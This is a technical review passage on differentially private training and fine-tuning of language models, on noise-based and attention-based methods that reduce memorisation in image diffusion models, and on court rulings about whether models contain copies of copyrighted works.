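A model that has failed to learn a fact usually writes something false rather than leaving a gap in the article. The study found that models fine-tuned with noise spread the probability for the next token over more candidates and shifted some of it to wrong answers.

### Why private models are smaller and their batches larger

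Google chose VaultGemma's size using a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and training plan. McKenna and colleagues derived the original version from BERT models, small networks that fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million weights. They trained each size with a fixed batch of 1,024 examples, once without noise and then at 18 noise levels. This gave them the error as a function of the number of weights M, the number of steps T and the noise-batch ratio σ/B.

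To plan a new model, a program lists the combinations of M, B and T that the computing budget allows. For each, it asks the privacy accountant for the smallest permitted σ and looks up the predicted error. The cost of a combination is approximately

operations = 6 × M × B × S × T

where S is the number of tokens in a sequence. In ordinary training, doubling the batch and halving the steps gives much the same model, up to a certain batch size. With added noise it usually gives a better one, because a larger batch dilutes the noise in each update.

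The same formula explains why private models are small. If we cut M to a tenth and make B ten times larger, training takes the same amount of compute. As long as σ hardly changes, σ/B falls by a factor of about ten. There are also fewer weights to add noise to, so the total length of the noise, which is σ√M/B in units of the clipping norm, falls by a factor of about 10 × √10, or 32. But a smaller model can store less, so at some point shrinking it further does more harm than good.

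For 10²² operations, the scaling law predicts a best model size of around 100 million weights, compared with 10 billion without privacy. McKenna and colleagues also tested the plan that ordinary scaling laws suggest for 10¹⁹ operations, roughly BERT-Large with batches of about 1,300, and it did poorly for most values of ε. To reach the same error as the optimal plan, the best of the three conventional plans they tried needed five times as much computing, and BERT-Large needed over a hundred times as much.

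With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, more computing power barely reduces the error beyond about 10²⁰ operations, when the best model has 114 million weights. Below that level, many combinations of model size and training settings come within 1% of the lowest error. McKenna and colleagues advise choosing the smaller model among them, since it needs less computing power to run after training.

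Training VaultGemma took about 3 × 10²³ operations by the same formula. Google first refitted the law, using seven trial runs per setting to find the best learning rate, and the finished model's error came within 1% of the prediction. This is good evidence that the law extends beyond BERT. However, the law predicts next-token error, and the results on Wikipedia articles show that this may reveal little about a model's knowledge of facts.

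### Private fine-tuning

Few developers can afford such a run, so most take an existing model and use DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on their own sensitive data, such as medical notes or customer emails. The guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data.

Private fine-tuning leaves mostly intact what the base model memorised in pretraining, its original training on general text. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) counted the pretraining passages that Pythia 1B, an open model, could still reproduce after private fine-tuning. With most methods, the count often stayed above 460. It fell noticeably only with prefix tuning, which trains a set of numbers placed before the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Even then, it fell only to about 430 at ε = 0.1.

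Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small matrices added alongside its weights. For Pythia 1B, this means training a million numbers instead of a billion. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, used LoRA to test how well noise protects details that recur in the fine-tuning data. They put 800 email addresses and phone numbers into the data, each between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that came before a detail and checked whether it output the detail.

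After ordinary fine-tuning, Gemma 2 2B leaked 88.1% of the details that appeared ten times in the training data, and Llama 3.2 1B leaked 64.4%. Gemma 3 1B leaked almost none of the details that appeared ten times, but 61.7% of those that appeared 50 times. VaultGemma, which was pretrained with privacy protection, leaked 45.8% of the details that appeared 50 times, so privacy in pretraining does not protect what a model learns later.

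Clipping without noise was unreliable. It delayed the leak in Llama 3.2 1B, but the model still leaked every detail repeated 50 times in training. In Gemma 3 1B, it raised the share of details leaked at 50 repeats to 83.3%. With noise at ε = 5, none of the four models leaked any details in 9,600 attempts, or when the researchers sampled ten random outputs for each detail. The results at ε = 3 and ε = 8 were the same at the frequencies tested.

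For a detail that occurs 50 times, the group rule turns ε = 5 into 250, which guarantees nothing. The protection at that level is therefore an experimental finding, and a more determined attacker might get past it. It also came at a high price in accuracy:

| Model | News topics, ordinary | News topics, ε = 5 | Inference, ordinary | Inference, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
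| Gemma 2 2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

In the inference task, a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another by choosing among three possible answers, so VaultGemma's 32.4% is no better than guessing. Combining private pretraining with private fine-tuning would protect both the pretraining and fine-tuning data, but here the resulting model could not do the task.

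Better settings would probably reduce these losses. Noor and colleagues used batches of 64 and the same learning rate for all three kinds of training so that the results would be comparable. They trained on about 83,000 examples (n) for about 3,900 steps (T). Larger batches would have kept reducing the noise up to a size of about 3,000, according to the rule of thumb from Ponomareva and colleagues, n√(ε/T). Batches that large would take far more computing, and a model that learns its task better may also remember more of the details.

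Marek and colleagues are more pessimistic about private fine-tuning, based on a different test, membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a given example was in the fine-tuning data. The score is the probability that the attack ranks a random training example above a random unseen one, so random guessing scores 0.5. At ε = 8, an attacker who had trained a similar model for comparison scored 0.73 on average when the fine-tuning data were unlike the pretraining data, and 0.78 when they were similar. An attacker with only the public base model for comparison scored 0.51 and 0.55. The attacker with a similar model scored 0.64 and 0.71 against LoRA, and 0.77 and 0.80 when all the weights were retrained. The researchers conclude that sensitive data needs very strict settings, such as ε below 0.1.

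That advice has a problem. Differential privacy limits the average score of any such attack to about e^ε/(1 + e^ε), provided that the training examples and the unseen ones are otherwise alike. At ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.525, yet the strong attack averaged 0.61 and 0.64. Part of the signal must therefore come from somewhere else. Perhaps the two sets of texts differed in other ways, or the training program did not deliver the ε it reported. Until someone finds the cause, the scores at ε = 8 are also hard to interpret.

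Published work on private fine-tuning from 2025 and 2026 mostly uses values of ε between 1 and 16, and nearly every set of values includes 8. At these levels a model can pick up the style of its new data without the content. In the hallucination study, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles it had never seen. On AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. With private fine-tuning, the share was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, the latter slightly below the model before fine-tuning. The private models often did better on perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, so a developer who checks only perplexity would miss the lower share of supported claims.

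In the same study, the researchers tested how often a fact must recur before a model learns it. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, in 15 passes through the data. Without noise, one occurrence per pass was enough. At ε = 30, a fact had to occur 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times.

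By contrast, VaultGemma can recite some repeated passages despite a much lower ε of 2, probably because its batches of half a million sequences reduce the noise in each update so much that the model can still memorise repeated text. Small fine-tuning runs use far smaller batches, so their updates are noisier. This noise often protects well beyond the formal guarantee, but it also stops the model from learning much.

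### Different memorisation at the same ε

Models with the same privacy guarantee can memorise very different amounts. Hu and colleagues found this with Llama 2 and invented author profiles, and again when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on Enron emails and tested for phone numbers and similar details. The differences grew with model size and ε and, in the author-profile tests, with the amount of data and how often the secrets occurred in it.

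This undermines the common use of ε as a threshold for approving models. Suppose a regulator tests one model with ε = 4, finds that it leaks nothing, and approves every model with ε ≤ 4. A model with ε = 3 and different training settings could still leak more than the one tested.

Some of the variation may come from errors in ε. Hu and colleagues shuffled their data, as most fine-tuning programs do, but calculated ε as if they had sampled the data at random. The resulting error depends on the training settings, so models with the same reported ε may have had different true values. They tried to measure the true values with an audit based on planted examples, but the estimates had almost no correlation with what the models had memorised (−0.13). The audit may have been too weak to detect the connection.

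The study is more useful as a guide to settings. In the Enron tests at ε = 4, the learning rate had the largest effect on memorisation and the batch size the smallest, about a quarter as large for the same proportional change. Two rules follow for models with the same ε:

- For the same total computing (batch size × steps), prefer larger batches and fewer steps.
- For the same product of computing and learning rate, prefer the lower learning rate and more computing.

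The first rule matches the usual advice for accuracy, but the second requires more computing without improving accuracy. If several acceptable models remain, Hu and colleagues suggest choosing the least accurate one that still does its job. In their tests, models chosen with this procedure consistently memorised less than the most accurate ones. The procedure doesn't require a list of secrets to test for, which helps when a developer doesn't know what the data contain.

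### Memory and time

DP-SGD is also slower than ordinary training and needs more memory. Ordinary training computes the sum of the gradients over a batch directly, without computing each one separately. DP-SGD must find the length of each example's gradient before clipping it. The simplest method is to store every gradient in the batch, but for a model with a billion weights, a single gradient takes 4 GB at four bytes per number, and a batch of 64 takes 256 GB. LoRA largely avoids this problem because it trains far fewer weights, and a gradient with a million entries takes only 4 MB.

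A method called ghost clipping finds the lengths without storing the gradients. In a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, an example's gradient G is a sum over its tokens, G = Σ bₜaₜᵀ. Here aₜ is the layer's input at token t, and bₜ states how the error would change with the layer's output there. The squared length of G is then

‖G‖² = Σₜ Σᵤ (aₜ · aᵤ)(bₜ · bᵤ)

with both sums running over the tokens. The right-hand side needs one number for each pair of tokens, and never G itself. VaultGemma's sequences of 1,024 tokens have about a million such pairs, while one of the large matrices in its feed-forward layers has 16 million entries. Once the program knows the lengths, it scales down each example's error accordingly and calculates the gradient of the whole batch in the ordinary way. The price is a second round of calculation.

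*Private Training Large-Scale Models with Efficient DP-SGD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the second round with a method called FlashDP, which clips each layer's gradient separately, so the program can finish one layer without waiting for the length of the whole gradient. On four graphics processors, FlashDP trained a Llama model with 13 billion weights at 90% of the speed of ordinary training and needed no extra memory. Clipping by layer can change the direction of an example's gradient, whereas clipping the whole gradient preserves it. The paper reports the same accuracy as other methods that clip by layer, so a developer who now clips whole gradients would still need to compare the accuracy of both approaches.

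Ghost clipping needs far more memory and computing for long texts, because the number of token pairs grows with the square of the text's length. At 16,000 tokens there are over 250 million pairs. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, in the 2026 conference paper *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, estimate the length of each gradient G instead. If v is a vector whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, the average of ‖Gv‖² over many such vectors equals ‖G‖², and calculating Gv takes only one pass over the tokens. A handful of random vectors is enough for an approximate length. Because the estimate is sometimes too low, some gradients will still be longer than the clipping norm after clipping, so the usual privacy proof no longer applies. The researchers give a new proof that accounts for this error and requires about as much noise as exact clipping. In fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B on long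 documents, the method matched the quality of exact clipping with much less memory and computing.

Another way to save time is to take fewer steps. In *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) train a second, small network during fine-tuning to adjust the clipping norms and the noise. They report 5.4% lower perplexity on average than with other private methods, and 71% fewer steps to reach the same quality. But the adjustments depend on the lengths of individual gradients and on the batch's error, both measured before noise is added, so they can carry information about the data into the model. The privacy accountant they describe counts only the noisy gradients, so the reported ε needs a proof that also covers the adjustments before it can be relied on as a guarantee.

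Faster clipping has not yet led to larger private models. Google released VaultGemma in September 2025 and described it as the largest open language model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. No developer appears to have released a larger one since, and Noor and colleagues still chose VaultGemma as the privately pretrained model for their tests in November 2026. This may be because, under the scaling law, a larger private model is only worth training with much more data and larger batches, even when clipping doesn't slow training.

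## Using noise to make image generators copy less

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise step by step. Developers can train one with DP-SGD, but Kothandaraman and Pytlarz (2025) point out in *Beyond Memorization* that meeting a meaningful privacy budget often requires enough noise to make the model much less useful. Most attempts to stop image generators copying therefore use noise without a privacy guarantee. Developers add it to the training images or the prompt, or adjust the random starting point from which the model produces an image.

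### Why a perfectly trained diffusion model only copies

To train a diffusion model, the program takes a training image x₀, picks a noise level σ and adds noise:

x = x₀ + σZ

Here Z contains an independent standard Gaussian value for each number in the image. The network takes x and σ and returns an estimate h(x, σ) of the clean image x₀. Training reduces the squared difference between the two. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, then repeatedly moves slightly towards the network's estimate and lowers σ, often for 50 steps.

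The best estimate is the average of all clean images that could have produced x, weighted by how likely each one is. The training program has only its n training images to average over, so the network that minimises the training error exactly would return

h(x, σ) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Generation thus moves the noisy image towards an average of all the training images, in which nearer images have more weight. Suppose images consist of a single pixel and the training set holds two of them, with the values 0 and 1. For a noisy value of 0.6 at σ = 1, the weights are 0.475 and 0.525, so the estimate is 0.525, a mixture of the two. At σ = 0.1, the second image has 99.995% of the weight and the estimate is practically 1. Generation ends with σ close to zero, where the estimate is the nearest training image, so the finished picture is a copy.

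*Does Generation Require Memorization?* (Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) explains that real diffusion models produce new images only because they fall short of this minimum. A small training set is easier to fit closely, so models copy more as the set shrinks. Shah and colleagues show the effect with very noisy inputs, which could have come from many different images. A network trained on plenty of data correctly returns a blur, while one trained on a small set returns a sharp picture.

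### Training on one fixed noisy copy

The early steps of generation, at high noise, settle the overall structure of the image, and the late steps fill in fine detail. Shah and colleagues therefore try to prevent memorisation at high noise and accept it at low noise. A model that borrows the texture of skin or hair from its training images can still produce a new face. Their algorithm works as follows:

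1. Choose a threshold noise level σₙ.
2. Before training starts, make one noisy copy of each image, xₙ = x₀ + σₙZ, and store it.
3. Draw each batch from the clean images and the noisy copies together.
4. For a clean image, pick a noise level below σₙ and train in the ordinary way.
5. For a noisy copy, pick a level σ above σₙ, add just enough further noise to reach it, and train with the ambient loss.

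The ambient loss is an error measure that lets a network learn to estimate clean images from noisy ones alone. It comes from Daras, Dimakis and Daskalakis (2024), in *Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie*. The noise in x has a total variance of σ², of which σₙ² was already in the stored copy. The share that the program added afterwards is

r = (σ² − σₙ²) / σ²

Nothing in x distinguishes the earlier noise from the later noise. The best estimate of the stored copy therefore lies a fraction r of the way from x to the best estimate of the clean image. The ambient loss compares that point with the copy itself:

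loss = ‖ r × h(x, σ) + (1 − r) × x − xₙ ‖²

For example, r is 3/4 when σₙ = 1 and σ = 2. Every quantity in the formula except the network's output is available without the clean image. Daras and colleagues prove that the network that minimises this loss, averaged over all possible noisy images, gives the best estimate of the clean image at every noise level above σₙ.

### Why the program must not redraw the copy

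Ordinary diffusion training also adds noise to every image, but it gives no protection because it draws new noise each time. If the program redrew the noisy copies on each pass through the data, a run with 10,000 passes would use 10,000 versions of each image. Averaging them would reduce noise of σₙ = 2 to 0.02 and reveal the original. The proof by Daras and colleagues also implies that, with an endless supply of new noisy copies, the ambient loss has the same minimum as ordinary training, namely the weighted average of clean training images.

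When only one noisy copy of each image is stored, the noise never averages out. Shah and colleagues prove that if a network fits the high-noise part perfectly, the image it is generating will exactly match one of the noisy copies at noise level σₙ. The network would have memorised that copy, but the copy does not contain enough information to recover the original fully. Noisy images are also harder to memorise, because noise has no pattern that a network could use to store it compactly.

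This does not rule out copying, because the network still trains on the clean images at noise levels below σₙ. If it fitted both the high-noise and low-noise parts perfectly, generation would first produce a noisy copy of a training image and then most likely restore the original. The noisy copy is usually closer to its own original than to any other training image, and the weights wᵢ magnify small differences in distance. The method therefore depends on the network fitting the low-noise part imperfectly, as ordinary diffusion models do. Shah and colleagues conjecture that joining the two parts does not normally lead to copies, and state that the method offers no privacy guarantee.

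They do give a theoretical reason why avoiding memorisation at high noise need not harm quality. It builds on earlier work by Feldman, who showed that a classifier may have to memorise lone examples of rare kinds to reach the best accuracy. Shah and colleagues prove a similar bound for diffusion models at a single noise level:

total error ≥ error on unseen images + τ × error on lone examples

When the data contain many rare kinds of image, τ is at least of the order of 1/n, so a model that fails to fit the lone examples performs worse. Noise makes different kinds of image overlap. Once a rare breed of dog is indistinguishable from other dogs, it no longer counts as a separate kind, and τ falls. The argument shows that high quality without memorisation is possible at high noise, but a given algorithm may not achieve it.

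### Results on small image collections

Shah and colleagues trained models from scratch on 300, 1,000 or 3,000 images. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between generated and real images, where lower is better. To count copies, they compared every generated image with its nearest training image, using a separate network that turns images into lists of features. They set three similarity thresholds for each collection, and the table uses the strictest, which represents an exact copy. FFHQ contains photographs of faces, CIFAR-10 contains very small pictures of animals and vehicles, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

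| Training images | FID, ordinary | FID, fixed copies | Copied, ordinary | Copied, fixed copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ, 300 | 16.21 | 15.05 | 47.9% | 29.9% |
| FFHQ, 1,000 | 12.26 | 11.30 | 33.9% | 7.5% |
| FFHQ, 3,000 | 6.42 | 6.46 | 0.46% | 0.42% |
| CIFAR-10, 300 | 25.10 | 23.91 | 56.6% | 9.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1,000 | 50.20 | 47.19 | 25.9% | 5.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 3,000 | 40.66 | 39.87 | 6.1% | 4.0% |

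Image quality, as measured by FID, improves as copying falls because the calculation compares 50,000 generated images with 50,000 real ones, nearly all of which the model has never seen. A model that keeps repeating 300 faces scores badly for lack of variety, even if the faces are sharp.

The benefit almost disappears with 3,000 FFHQ images, where even ordinary training produces few copies. The method is thus most useful for small collections, such as scans of a rare disease. But nearly a third of the faces generated by the model trained on 300 images are still copies at the strictest threshold, and half pass the loosest one, which marks possible copies.

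Shah and colleagues chose the values of σₙ behind these results to match the FID of ordinary training. For FFHQ with 300 images, they also varied σₙ to map the whole trade-off between quality and copying. Values from 0.4 to 4 gave different balances, all better than ordinary training. At σₙ = 4, the FID was almost as good as with ordinary training on 1,000 images. Values far outside the range give results like those of ordinary training, because the noisy copies are nearly clean if σₙ is too low, and the clean images also cover the noise levels that determine the picture's structure if it is too high.

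The range of 0.4 to 4 can't be used directly in the published algorithm, which multiplies the image by √(1 − σ²) as it adds noise, so its σ cannot exceed 1. The range presumably refers to the simpler scale used in the formulas above, where the image isn't scaled down. On the algorithm's scale, it would be about 0.37 to 0.97.

### Training only on noisy images

Earlier versions of ambient diffusion kept clean images out of training altogether. This is necessary when no clean images exist, as in some medical scanning. Daras and colleagues also proposed this method to reduce copying, and used it to fine-tune Stable Diffusion XL, a large text-to-image model. To learn the noise levels below σₙ, they added a second loss that penalises disagreement between the network's estimates at neighbouring noise levels.

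The difficulty is fine detail, which noisy images hardly contain. Shah and colleagues compared the approaches on FFHQ:

| Training data | FID, 300 images | Copied, 300 images | FID, 1,000 images | Copied, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 16.21 | 47.9% | 12.26 | 33.9% |
| Images with parts masked out | 23.40 | 30.3% | 15.73 | 10.1% |
| Noisy images only | 27.92 | 10.6% | 25.57 | 6.5% |
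| Clean images and fixed noisy copies | 15.05 | 29.9% | 11.30 | 7.5% |

With 1,000 images, the combined method copies about as little as training on noisy images alone, and its FID is less than half as high. With 300 images, the choice is less clear because the noisy-only model copies a third as often as the combined one. A developer who cares more about preventing copying than about sharp pictures could reasonably prefer the noisy-only model, although a higher σₙ in the combined method might narrow the gap.

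Kothandaraman and Pytlarz propose a training method without noise that targets chosen features, such as the look of a cartoon character. For each image, the program calculates one gradient for a harmless caption and another for a caption that describes the protected features, then subtracts from the first gradient its component along the second. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 on 2,413 video frames, and adding the method to other measures against copying reduced the average similarity to the training frames from 0.62 to 0.22. The method nearly doubles the training time. Their proof that the model cannot learn the protected features applies only when the program subtracts the whole component. Doing so made training unstable, so they subtracted a tenth of it, and the proof therefore does not cover their experimental result.

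### When the caption triggers the copy

Training on fixed noisy copies of images does little to reduce copying in models that generate images from text. When Shah and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 10,000 captioned images, the method lowered the average similarity between a generated image and its nearest training image only from 0.378 to 0.373. Copying in these models comes mostly from the caption. For a few prompts, the model produces the same training image whatever random noise it starts from.

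This happens through the way in which the prompt steers generation. A text encoder, a separate network, first turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of vectors that represent its tokens. At each step, the image network then predicts the noise twice, once with the embedding and once with an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference:

prediction = empty + s × (prompted − empty)

The factor s is usually about 7. For memorised prompts, the difference is abnormally large, so it steers almost any starting noise towards the same picture.

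Adding Gaussian noise to the embedding, so that e becomes e + σZ, weakens this link. The noise can be added during training or when a user submits a prompt. In the fine-tuning test, adding it during training reduced the average similarity from 0.378 to 0.319, but raised the FID from 18.18 to 20.55. Adding the fixed noisy copies lowered the similarity to 0.308. A different method, based on the size of the prompt's influence, reduced the similarity to 0.208 alone and to 0.192 with the fixed copies, which also improved its FID from 21.44 to 20.74. The noisy copies are therefore worth adding to a text-to-image model only after another method has dealt with the captions.

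Stronger noise removes the prompt's meaning along with its association with the training image, because the same vectors carry both. When the noise is as long as the embedding, the cosine similarity between the noisy and original embeddings is typically about 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. With noise three times as long, it falls to 0.32. The factor s then amplifies these changes.

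### Random words in the prompt

A developer who cannot retrain the model can still change how it runs when someone generates an image. These changes leave the memorised images in the weights, so they protect a model only if it stays behind a web service. Anyone who can download the model can run it without the changes.

The simplest change is to insert random tokens or numbers into the prompt, or to replace some of its words at random. In *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested insertion on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 500 prompts known to cause copying. They measured copying with SSCD, which uses a network trained to detect copies to score how similar two images are. Researchers often treat images that score above 0.5 as copies. The CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt.

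| Random tokens added | Copying (SSCD) | Fit to the prompt (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.544 | 0.301 |
| 1 | 0.479 | 0.290 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.278 |
| 4 | 0.340 | 0.261 |
| 6 | 0.273 | 0.241 |

Adding six random tokens to the prompt halves the copying score but also lowers the CLIP score by a fifth. In *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) found irrelevant objects in images generated from prompts with random tokens.

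*Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) suggests why a few random words achieve so little. The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads short prompts to 77 tokens by repeating the end-of-text marker. Because the encoder's training made this marker's embedding a summary of the whole prompt, the image network receives that summary dozens of times. When Kim and No blanked out the embeddings of the prompt's words, much of the memorised image remained, with a similarity of 0.42 to the original output. Blanking out the padding instead reduced the similarity to 0.07. A random word presumably alters the summary a little, but the image network still receives the summary in every padding position.

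Kim and No's remedy fills the empty positions with exclamation marks and blanks out the end marker, without any randomness. They tested it on 458 prompts that reliably produce copies, and measured how similar the images were to those the model generates without protection. The average similarity was 0.08 with this remedy, 0.58 with random tokens and 0.53 with random numbers, while the CLIP score was 0.31 for all three. On the 500 prompts that Joo and colleagues also used, similarity was higher, at 0.39 with the remedy and 0.70 with random tokens. Kim and No argue that many of those prompts are not truly memorised, but the result also suggests that padding isn't the only cause of copying.

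The average similarity for random tokens also doesn't show how much results vary between attempts. For the same prompt, the standard deviation was typically 0.32, so only some attempts reproduce the training image. A user who wants the copy can try again, as with sampled text.

### Adjusting the starting noise

Diffusion models start each image from random noise, but this randomness alone doesn't stop them from copying training images when given memorised prompts. With some starting noise, though, the model stops moving towards the training image earlier than with others. Initial-noise adjustment looks for such noise before generation begins, changing it in small steps until the prompt's influence on the network's first prediction falls to a target value. A variant adjusts the starting noise for a whole batch of images together.

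This method is a form of optimisation, although its name suggests a noise defence, because it replaces random starting noise with noise that the program has selected for a purpose. Prompt optimisation does the same with the other input, leaving the starting noise alone and adjusting the prompt's embedding until the prompt's influence is small enough. Adding Gaussian noise to the embedding or random tokens to the prompt is noise injection in the proper sense, since both change the prompt without regard to the result.

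In the tests by Joo and colleagues, lower targets made the images resemble both the training image and the prompt less. Lowering the target from 1.5 to 0.7 reduced the copying score from 0.359 to 0.173 and the CLIP score, which measures the match to the prompt, from 0.285 to 0.251. Initial-noise adjustment led to considerably less copying than four random tokens (0.227 against 0.340) at nearly the same CLIP score (0.265 against 0.261). It also fails in different ways. Lian and colleagues describe blurred images, missing texture and visible artefacts.

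### Comparison with attention-based methods

The main competing methods change the network's cross-attention, which determines how strongly each part of the image responds to each token of the prompt. In memorised prompts, a few tokens receive far more attention than the rest. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026) describes how to find these tokens at every step and reduce their weight. The full method, GUARD, also pushes the image away from what the unmodified prompt would produce.

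The test covered only prompts with copying scores above 0.7 and distinguished verbatim copies, which are nearly identical to a training image, from template copies, which keep the image's composition but vary in small ways. For each method, the table gives the lowest copying score among settings that lowered the CLIP score by no more than about 15%.

| Method | Kind | Stable Diffusion 1.4, verbatim | Stable Diffusion 1.4, template | Stable Diffusion 2.0, template |
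|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.735 |
| Random tokens | Random noise | 0.328 | 0.617 | 0.543 |
| Initial-noise adjustment | Optimisation | 0.191 | 0.479 | 0.401 |
| Prompt optimisation | Optimisation | 0.115 | 0.545 | 0.260 |
| Attention rescaling by a fixed rule | Attention | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.356 |
| GUARD | Attention and guidance | 0.079 | 0.517 | 0.193 |

Random tokens perform worst in all three columns, and their average on template copies stays above 0.5. Initial-noise adjustment is the best method for template copies from Stable Diffusion 1.4 but does worse than prompt optimisation in the other two columns. Template copying is harder for every method to reduce. Zhao and colleagues found that it involves unusual attention to several tokens at once, and that the end marker, which the fixed rule targets, has no special role.

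Other attention methods gave similar results. Joo and colleagues spread the attention over neighbouring tokens and then strengthen the prompt's words. They call the spreading Gaussian because its weights follow a bell curve, but it adds no random values. With one of its settings, the method matched initial-noise adjustment's copying score of 0.227 and had a better CLIP score, 0.273 against 0.265. Lian and colleagues trace copying to a few attention heads, units that each calculate attention separately. Suppressing the heads most suspected of causing copying in the first four of 16 layers reduced the copying score on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.512 to 0.158 and the CLIP score from 0.301 to 0.259. Doing this in all 16 layers reduced the copying score to 0.069, but the CLIP score fell to 0.174.

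Scores from different papers are not comparable. For 219 memorised prompts on unprotected Stable Diffusion 2.0, Joo and colleagues report an average copying score of 0.295, while Lian and colleagues report 0.631. They may have compared the outputs with different reference images. The ranking of methods within each study is more reliable, although most of these studies introduce a new method and rank it first. The studies also rely mainly on two models from 2022. When Joo and colleagues applied their settings to DeepFloyd IF, a model with a different text encoder, template copies fell from 56 to 29 out of 144 images, a smaller effect than on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

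### Time per image

Two of the studies measured running time on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using different graphics processors. The per-image times for Lian and colleagues are their totals for 500 images divided by 500.

| Method | Kim and No, seconds | Lian and colleagues, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Changed padding | 3.17 | – |
| Random tokens | 3.31 | 5.5 |
| Prompt optimisation | 3.55 | 3.0 |
| Initial-noise adjustment | – | 4.8 |
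| Attention rescaling by a fixed rule | 3.37 | 2.2 |
| Suppressing attention heads | – | 2.2 |

Changed padding takes about as long as generation without protection. The two studies disagree about how long random tokens take. Kim and No's shorter time is more plausible, because adding words to a prompt requires no extra work from the image network. The longer time probably reflects a slow implementation. Initial-noise adjustment takes about twice as long as attention rescaling because the program has to run the network and calculate gradients before it can begin the image.

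A service can limit the loss of quality by treating only suspicious prompts. It can identify them by how strongly the prompt influences the first step of generation, which takes little computation to check. Joo and colleagues set a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary prompts and 58% of memorised ones. Treating only the flagged prompts lowered the average copying score from 0.549 to 0.348, while treating every prompt lowered it to 0.208. Such a filter matters most when the defence adds random tokens, because these make any prompt less precise. Methods that barely affect ordinary images do not need one. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in quality when they reduced attention on 200 ordinary prompts, and Kim and No report almost none when they changed the padding on 1,500.

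## Protecting copyrighted works with randomised models

The methods that make image generators copy less lower a similarity score, but they don't guarantee that a copy is unlikely. Several researchers have tried to prove a limit on the probability of copying, and they based its form on copyright law. In the United States and many other countries, a copyright holder who alleges copying must show that the defendant had access to the work, meaning a reasonable opportunity to see it, and that the defendant's work is substantially similar to original parts of it. In an example from the US Supreme Court, two poets who know nothing of each other write identical poems, and both poems are original because neither poet copied the other.

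A generative model has had access to everything in its training data, and its outputs are random, so nobody can inspect them all in advance. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) therefore compare the probability that the model produces something close to a work with the probability that a model that had never seen the work would do the same. If the probabilities are almost equal, a match is about as accidental as one produced without access to the work.

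### What courts have said about memorisation

Limiting a model's outputs helps a developer only if liability depends on outputs, and courts disagree about whether a model that has memorised a work is itself a copy of it. In July 2026 a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a German music collecting society, against Suno, a US company whose model generates songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists four infringements the court found for six songs: copying for training in the United States, copying through memorisation in the model in Germany, offering the model to the public, and the outputs. The court reasoned that a model contains a copy if the original can be extracted from it, and compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store a work with some loss. Rath (2026) reports in *Klage der Gema* that Suno must pay damages. GEMA had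 already won a case against OpenAI, according to *Gema setzt sich vor Gericht gegen KI-Musikgenerator Suno durch* (2026).

According to The Freelance, the Munich ruling directly contradicts an English one. In 2025 the High Court in London rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images that Stability AI had infringed its copyright in the UK. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

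The EU's Court of Justice has not yet decided whether training a language model on protected works involves reproducing them. Advocate General Szpunar (2026), an adviser to the Court, took the view in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* that it does. But Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical in that case and recommends that the Court not answer them.

Two US lower courts had accepted training as fair use by July 2025 (Verfassungsblog, 2025), and more than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI are pending. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They find that outcome unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these cases, though he was not doing so at the time of writing.

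A defence that changes only the outputs would still leave one of the infringements on the Munich court's view, because the memorised work remains in the weights. The same defence could matter a great deal under the test that Lemley and Cooper expect if it makes extraction hard.

### Near access-freeness

Vyas and colleagues call a model k-near access-free if, for every protected work C in the training data, every prompt x and every output y,

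p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x)

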